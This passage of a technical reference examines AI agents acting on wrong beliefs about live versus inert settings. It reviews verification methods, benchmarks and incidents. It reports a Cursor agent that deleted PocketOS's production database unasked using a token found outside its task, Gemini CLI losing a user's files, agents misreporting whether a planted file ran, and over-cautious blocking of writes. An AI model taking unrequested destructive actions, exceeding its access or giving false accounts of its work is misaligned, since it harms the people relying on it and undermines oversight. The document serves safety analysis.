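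In this design, the harness runs the check only when the reply is unclear and accepts a reply of "success" without checking. The check would therefore never run in the OpenSSH example, where every command succeeded. To catch inert edits, the harness would have to check after every write, as SHIELDS does with its security scans. The postcondition must also describe the outcome, such as "the server offers no login method that accepts a password". If it only required the file to contain "no", the inert edit would pass.

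Someone also has to write each postcondition. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues wrote theirs by hand for two tasks and suggest finding ways to generate them automatically.

### Which errors each method can catch

The methods differ in whether they can detect that a supposedly live point is inert, or that a supposedly inert point is live:

| Method | Point is inert but the agent believes it is live | Point is live but the agent believes it is inert |
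|---|---|---|
| EnvProbe | Yes, if the belief is on the agent's list | Yes, if the belief is on the agent's list |
| ACCORD | Yes, if the reviewer looks for what could override the change | Yes, if the reviewer looks for what depends on the point |
| BlackSwan | Yes, if the agent thinks of the possibility and a read can test it, or at the final check | Yes, if the agent thinks of the possibility and a read can test it |
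| Deterministic checks | Rarely, for example when an edit would reach the wrong copy | No |
| Postcondition checks | Yes, if they run after every write and test the outcome | Only after the damage, and only if they cover what the agent damaged |

Most of these entries are inferred from how the methods work, because none of the trials measured how often agents chose inert points. Oh and colleagues sorted AppWorld failures into missing changes, unwanted changes and wrong values. These errors come from misunderstanding the request or the user's data. An agent might be good at finding a third canceled meeting and still never suspect that a setting does nothing.

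BlackSwan's prompt lists five kinds of mistake to look for. An overridden setting would fall under "hidden state", which covers anything already in the environment that could change the outcome of an action. The prompt's examples are the contents of a shopping cart or an account. A version for servers could instead include other settings files, programs that restore old values, and processes that haven't reloaded. Researchers would have to test whether this helps.

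FixedBench, the set of reports of bugs that developers had already fixed, would be a convenient first test. An agent using BlackSwan could suspect that the bug was gone and try to reproduce it. Sonnet often recognized that a bug was gone but edited the code anyway. BlackSwan's harness would withhold such an edit, at least until the agent had used up its redrafts. The half-fixed bugs from the same study would show whether the method also made agents give up on repairs that were still needed.

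A test on running services could use pairs of servers that look the same at first, where the obvious setting takes effect on one server but is overridden on the other. Other pairs could contain a seemingly unused file that is safe to delete on only one of the servers. Researchers could count useless edits, harmful deletions, false reports of success and cases where the agent wrongly refused to act.

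### The case against always probing

One objection to BlackSwan is its ninefold increase in cost, which would matter to a company that runs millions of simple tasks. The gain also shrinks when the agent is already good. At the prices Oh and colleagues used, each additional challenge task completed with BlackSwan cost about $1.50 for Qwen3.5-27B and more than $5 for GLM-5.3-Flash.

Whether that is too much depends on how much damage a mistake would do. In the earlier value-of-information example, probing was worthwhile even when the chance of an inert setting was as low as 2%, because an unnoticed failure would be so damaging. A few dollars is a small price for not leaving a server open to attackers. A harness can also run deterministic checks on every action, since they take almost no time or money, and save the slower methods for actions that are hard to undo.

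Probing also takes time. In *SRE-Marathon*, agents had only minutes to repair each fault, and a long investigation could use up that time. Choosing better probes may help more than running more of them. In *AdaExploreBench*, Wang, Lai and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to work out hidden rules that could change without notice. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ran 113 different probes per task on average and scored 52.9%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash ran 88 and scored 67.3%. But Llama 3.1 8B ran only about five and scored 8.1%.

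A third objection is that agents may become too cautious, as they did with some prompts on FixedBench. BlackSwan blocked more than half of the writes it reviewed, which could frustrate a person who had to approve each new draft. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that when a request is ambiguous, the agent may keep raising the same suspicion that it cannot settle. They suggest that the agent then ask the user.

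BlackSwan's caution did not lower overall success. A blocked write leads to another draft, so a mistaken objection usually adds some time and expense rather than making the task fail. Althoubi suggests a similar approach for commands, where the harness blocks only those that are certainly invalid and warns about doubtful options.

The last objection is that probing can change something. In *InfraBench*, agents destroyed data by opening a database before copying its log. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether models account for such effects with 60 short stories about time travel. In each story, the agent can read records about the past, then travel back once and change something. Whatever it has read stays true, so reading a record can prevent the change it needs to make.

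In one story, a troupe needs a dragon head for a dance, and there is a 70% chance that somebody forgot to load it onto the van. The agent can travel back in time and load it. But if the agent first looks at a photo taken after the van left and sees the head still in the hall, it can no longer change that. Looking at the photo reduces the chance of success from 100% to 30%. The agent should read the record that names the gate where the troupe must meet, but not look at the photo.

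Zhang ran five models through a total of 20,520 episodes. Half of the stories contained a record that the agent should not read. The table shows how often the models read it and how often they succeeded in those stories. The best possible strategy succeeded 91% of the time.

| | Read the harmful record | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 4% | 89% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 28% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 39% | 76% |
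| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 67% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72% | 45% |

Haiku, Luna and Sonnet seem to have understood the rule. When reading had no side effects, they played almost perfectly. After reading a harmful record, they usually either gave up the change they needed or attempted it while acknowledging it would fail. In one story, Haiku worked out that it had a 60% chance of success if it left a photo unread, and noted what would happen if the photo showed the wrong thing. It then looked at the photo without comparing the two options. Looking cut its chance to 30%.

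Reminders helped these three models, but none helped GPT-4o-mini. A one-sentence reminder in the rule that reading can make some changes impossible cut the three models' harmful reads by between a third and a half. With a similar reminder under every record, the three models read the harmful record in only 1% to 6% of episodes and still read the records they needed.

The stories are artificial, and Zhang's rules include the effect of reading, which real systems rarely state. Zhang suggests that a warning in each tool's description might work better than a general instruction, but didn't test this. Zhang also cites another benchmark in which similar notes had no measurable effect.

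Methods that depend on read-only probes also need a way to identify which actions only read. In AppWorld, BlackSwan classifies requests by type and treats every GET request, the standard web request for retrieving data, as safe. That works if the service follows the convention that GET requests don't change data. On a server where opening a database erases its log, a harness that classified opening a file as a read would let the agent erase the log during its check.

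## Incident reports: damage from mistaken beliefs about what was live

The experiments described so far ran on test systems, where a wrong deletion lowers an agent's score. On a real system, the same mistake can lose money or destroy data. The people involved or a regulator described each of the four incidents below in enough detail to reconstruct most of what happened. The first two, at the trading firm Knight Capital and the software company GitLab, were human mistakes with no AI involved. AI agents made the mistakes in the other two.

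### Knight Capital, 2012: unused code that a flag switched on (human error)

Knight Capital was a US brokerage that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. One of its programs, SMARS, received customers' orders, called parent orders, and sent smaller child orders to the stock exchanges to fill them. SMARS contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when a parent order was complete, and didn't test afterward whether Power Peg still worked.

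These details come from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

In July 2012, Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors that would start on August 1. It wrote new code for SMARS to replace Power Peg, and reused an old flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order. The flag had once activated Power Peg and would now activate the new code. This was safe only if Power Peg was gone from every server that received such orders. Nobody at Knight realized that one server still had it:

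1. From July 27, Knight installed the new code in stages. A technician missed one of the eight servers.
2. At about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an internal system began sending staff e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
3. When the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete.
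4. While trying to stop this, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven working servers. Flagged orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million. It also paid $12 million to settle SEC charges (SEC, 2013).

Power Peg had been inert for years only because nothing set its flag, and Knight was about to start setting it. A log of its use would probably have been empty, so a developer could reasonably have concluded that the code was dead. The staged installation was also unlikely to reveal the missed server, because the program that used the flag had not yet begun.

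The easiest check was to compare the code on the eight servers, which a short script can do without changing anything. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have averted the losses. Comparing the servers during the crisis would also have shown that the new code was protecting the other seven. The e-mails were also a clue, because a message about a function that nobody had used for nine years suggests that something was calling it.

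### GitLab, 2017: the wrong database and the missing backups (human error)

GitLab runs a website where developers store and discuss their code. In January 2017 the site had two database servers. The primary, db1, handled all the work, and the secondary, db2, kept a copy in case the primary failed.

According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), heavy load that evening caused the secondary database to fall too far behind the primary to catch up. Engineers had to copy everything from the primary again, so they emptied the secondary's data folder, but the copying program hung without any useful output. After several attempts, one engineer suspected that the program had left files in the folder and decided to delete the folder. The engineer believed the command would run on the secondary, but it ran on the primary.

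The engineer noticed within a second or two and stopped the deletion. By then only about 4.5 GB of roughly 300 GB remained, according to an earlier report by GitLab (2017).

The engineer deleted the folder a second time because of a misread null result. Another engineer, who wasn't there that night, later explained that the copying program normally waits in silence until the primary starts sending data. GitLab's staff instructions didn't mention this, and the program's official documentation didn't make it clear.

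The engineers then looked for a backup. They had several forms of protection, at least on paper:

| Protection | What the engineers found |
|---|---|
| Daily database backup | The storage folder was empty |
| Secondary database | They had already erased it |
| Snapshots of whole disks | Nobody had turned them on for the database servers |
| Daily snapshot for the test system | It worked but was almost 24 hours old |
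| Extra snapshot for the test system | It worked and was about six hours old |

The daily backup failed because it used a program for version 9.2 of the database software, while the database ran version 9.6. GitLab's software chose the version by looking for a database folder on the same machine. The backup job ran on a machine that had no such folder, so the software defaulted to 9.2. Each failure triggered an e-mail, but the receiving mail server rejected it because it lacked the right authentication. Staff had left disk snapshots off because they assumed the other backups were enough.

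GitLab restored the site from the six-hour-old snapshot, which an engineer had made that afternoon for an unrelated test. The site was down for about 18 hours. GitLab permanently lost about six hours of database changes, which it estimated to include 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. The code was stored separately and survived.

Both errors this reference covers occurred in one night. The engineer mistook a live database for one that was safe to erase, and the company had been relying on a backup job that produced nothing. A working daily backup might not have saved more data, because it could have been older than the snapshot, but GitLab listed the failed backups among the reasons recovery took so long.

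Printing the server's name before deleting anything would have immediately exposed the engineer's mistake. But an engineer who feels sure which server it is has little reason to check, so GitLab planned to make the name more prominent in the command prompt. The easiest way to check the backups was to look in the storage folder. That would not show whether a backup could be restored, which GitLab also planned to test automatically.

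### Gemini CLI, 2025: files moved to a folder that may not have existed

Gemini CLI is a Google agent that works through typed commands. In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager who was trying it out, asked it to rename the folder it was working in and move the contents to a new folder named "anuraag_xyz project". The agent replied that it couldn't rename the folder it was in and proposed creating the new folder and moving the files there.

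The agent ran the command to create the folder, then commands to move files into it. Gupta couldn't find the new folder on the desktop and asked the agent to undo the changes. The agent searched without success, then wrote that it had "failed you completely and catastrophically". The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* links to Gupta's report on the project's issue tracker and to a record of the session.

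WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) summarizes Gupta's analysis. The agent believed it had created the destination folder, but the command had failed. When the destination folder doesn't exist, the Windows "move" command renames the file to the folder's name. Each file therefore got the same name and overwrote the previous one, leaving only the last.

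The last part of this explanation is doubtful. Gupta acknowledged knowing almost nothing about how the Windows command works and wrote the analysis with the help of AI. In a Hacker News thread copied on frontpage, one developer pointed out that Windows refuses to move several files to a single file name and stops with an error. Another noted that repeated overwriting should have left one file with the folder's name, but the session showed no such file.

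A few commenters suspected that the harness was at fault. The agent was supposed to create the new folder outside the project folder, where it had said it could not look. If the harness also blocked the command to create the folder, the agent may not have received a clear error. Nobody in the discussion established where the files went.

Whatever the answer, the agent's basic mistake was moving the user's only copies to a folder without checking that the folder existed. The simplest check was to list the folder right after creating it, and Gupta also identified this missing check as the central failure. If the harness prevented the agent from listing the folder, that would have been a reason to stop.

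The agent could also have written the move command so that it would fail if the destination folder didn't exist. One commenter did this by ending the destination's name with a backslash, which tells Windows that the destination must be a folder. When the folder didn't exist, Windows reported an error and moved nothing. Moving a copy of one unimportant file first would have worked as a sentinel change.

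The loss was probably small, because Gupta had set up a separate folder for experiments with coding agents.

### PocketOS, 2026: a deletion that reached production

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. In April 2026 it kept its data with the hosting company Railway. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Crane, described how Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database, which customers depended on. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the deletion to April 24.

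Two press reports misstated which company Cursor belongs to. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, wrote that Anthropic operates Cursor, and Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, at one point attributed Cursor to Railway. Cursor is a separate company that provided the agent, while Anthropic provided the model and Railway provided the hosting.

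The agent was doing a routine job in staging, a test environment that resembles production, when it ran into credentials that didn't match. It decided to solve the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for a token, a secret code that authorizes requests to Railway, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. It then sent a single request to delete the volume. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

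When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It also wrote that it had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume, or read how Railway's volumes work.

Railway's statement confirms that the volume belonged to production but does not explain how the agent chose it. The agent may have mistaken a production volume for a staging one, or believed that staging and production had separate copies of a volume they shared. The request, as Crane reproduced it, identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers and did not specify an environment, so nothing in it limited the deletion to staging.

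According to Railway's account, in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. Railway's staff confirmed this difference in a reply to sungkhum, in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API.

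The accounts also differ on whether the token's access could have been restricted. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could delete volumes. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted by environment, resource or type of operation. According to Abdelwahab, customers could limit a token to one project or one environment, but this token had access to the whole account. Abdelwahab conceded that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious. Part of Crane's complaint stands, because Abdelwahab lists no token limited to a job such as managing web addresses, apart from permissions for outside apps.

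Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* reports that the developer gave the model access to production. The agent found the token on its own, according to both first-hand accounts, but somebody had stored it where the agent could read it.

The loss seemed severe at first. According to Crane, Railway kept a volume's ordinary backups with the volume, so they disappeared with it. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, rental companies had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild the records from payments, calendars and e-mails.

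Leib reported that Railway then recovered the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane. Railway had kept separate backups at another site, and Abdelwahab explained that the deletion had made backups look unavailable on the website. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* described the recovery as apparently complete. Unlike GitLab, which had counted on backups that didn't exist, PocketOS spent more than a day believing it had lost data that Railway had backed up.

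The easiest check was a read-only lookup of which environment and which service used the volume. If the agent couldn't find that out, it could have asked Crane. It could also have checked whether deleting the volume would help. Abdelwahab described the problem the agent was trying to fix as unrelated. If so, the volume had no bearing on the agent's task but was live for PocketOS's customers, and either fact would have been a reason to leave it alone.

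### What an agent's explanation is worth

Crane presented the agent's answer as a confession "on the record, in writing", and many news reports repeated it. The answer is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. A language model asked "why did you do that?" writes a plausible answer based on the conversation so far. By then the conversation includes the result and the user's anger, so an answer about guessing and broken rules is likely regardless of what happened earlier.

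The agent may never have considered which environment the volume belonged to. That would call for a different remedy than a wrong guess. An instruction to verify guesses could help an agent that guesses, but an agent that never considers the question needs an outside prompt, such as a harness that displays the environment before every deletion.

Developers in the Hacker News thread disagreed about whether such questions are useful. One argued that a model has no access to the reasons for its earlier actions and can only imitate how a person would answer. Another replied that the model can still read the session's record, often faster than the user can, and may spot a command whose failure it had missed. A third proposed testing the model by inventing a history of actions and asking it to explain them. If it gives equally confident reasons for things it never did, its explanations of real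 actions deserve little trust.

Gemini answered that the command to create the folder had "likely failed silently". This guess about the recorded commands may be right, but accounts of the incident started from it even though the developers who examined the details couldn't reconcile them with it. In the module-shadowing experiment, some agents also reported that a planted file had not run when the monitor showed that it had.

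Commands, their results and anything the agent wrote before it acted are better evidence of what it believed than its later explanation. For PocketOS, the request shows that the agent deleted the volume by its ID, and the accounts agree that it had been working in staging. This fits the belief the agent later described, but it also fits an agent that had no belief on the matter. The evidence about GitLab's engineer is stronger, because the engineer stopped the deletion immediately on seeing the server's name, as someone would who had believed it was the other server.

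### Missing safeguards or mistaken beliefs?

Most people who investigated these incidents put less weight on the mistaken belief than on what let it do so much damage. The SEC charged Knight with lacking adequate controls, not with forgetting a server. SMARS had no check comparing outgoing orders with incoming ones, and no limit on the company's total exposure that would stop trading automatically. GitLab decided to focus on fast recovery and clearer labels instead of blocking particular commands, because data can be lost in many other ways. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, and Abdelwahab's remedies were narrower tokens and a way to undo every deletion.

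This view has a lot in its favor. A token limited to staging would have stopped the deletion at PocketOS whatever the agent believed, and a 48-hour delay would have made it easy to reverse. A company can list the databases it must not lose, even though nobody can list every false belief an agent might form. Written rules for the agent are a poor substitute for these safeguards. The rule the agent quoted prohibited "destructive/irreversible git commands", which concern the history of a project's code. Deleting a volume plainly went against its purpose, but the rule didn't mention volumes, and nothing enforced it.

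Still, permissions would not have prevented all of these incidents. GitLab's engineer needed to be able to erase a database folder because that was part of the job, and Gupta had asked the agent to move those files. Narrower access doesn't help when an agent is allowed to take an action but is wrong about its effect. If commenters were right about Gemini's harness, a restriction may even have caused the failure by blocking a command without making it clear that the command had been blocked.

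Safeguards can also be inert. GitLab's backup job ran every day and saved nothing. Railway's 48-hour delay protected volumes on one route but not on the other. Knight's limit on order prices didn't apply to the 212 orders that caused the losses, because they had arrived before the market opened. Knight's main risk-monitoring tool showed positions building up but could not stop new orders. A company that relies on a safeguard therefore has to test it under the conditions in which it should work.

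Most of the damage required both a mistaken belief and a missing safeguard, so there is little use in asking which was the real cause. Safeguards are the better first step against deletions because they limit the harm from errors that no probe catches. They help much less when an edit has no effect. For example, a narrower token or a delayed deletion would not have helped the owner of the OpenSSH server discover that it still accepted passwords.

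### What gets reported

Case reports can establish that a mechanism occurs outside the laboratory and what damage it can do. These four show people and agents acting on the wrong target when a few seconds of checking would have exposed the error. They can't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many similar actions went well or how many similar accidents went unpublished. They also don't show whether agents make such mistakes more often than people do.

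Whether an incident becomes public depends only partly on the size of the loss. A regulator investigated Knight's loss, and GitLab chose to publish its notes and broadcast the recovery live. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views by the end of April. *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, which johanstivenrengifo posted on Railway's own forum, received no replies. The user had asked an AI agent to analyze a connection error. By the user's account, the agent deleted the database, set up a new one and left an empty disk.

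Collections of incidents have the same bias. The OECD runs a monitor that gathers cases automatically from news reports, so an accident that no journalist covers is unlikely to appear. Its machine-written summaries can also mislead anyone who uses them to count incidents. OECD's *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025) combines the loss of user files with a separate problem, security flaws that let attackers steal data. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records the deletion of all backups and significant data loss, although Railway later recovered the data.

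Edits to inert points are even less likely to produce a report, because nothing breaks and so nobody looks for a cause. If the owner later discovers the problem, it looks like an old fault that nobody had fixed, and few people would search an agent's records from months earlier to explain it.

The public learned that GitLab's backups were failing only because an engineer erased the wrong database. If the engineer had run the same command on the intended server, there would have been no outage, and the backup job might have kept failing. Such failures can go unreported until an accident exposes them, so the small number of published cases in which an agent edited something inert is almost no evidence that such edits are rare.

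Companies could collect better figures than news reports provide. A host that delays deletions could count the ones customers cancel and compare those requested by agents with those requested by people, though it would miss mistakes that nobody noticed in time. To measure how often edits are inert, a company could test a random sample of finished tasks to see whether each change had its intended effect.
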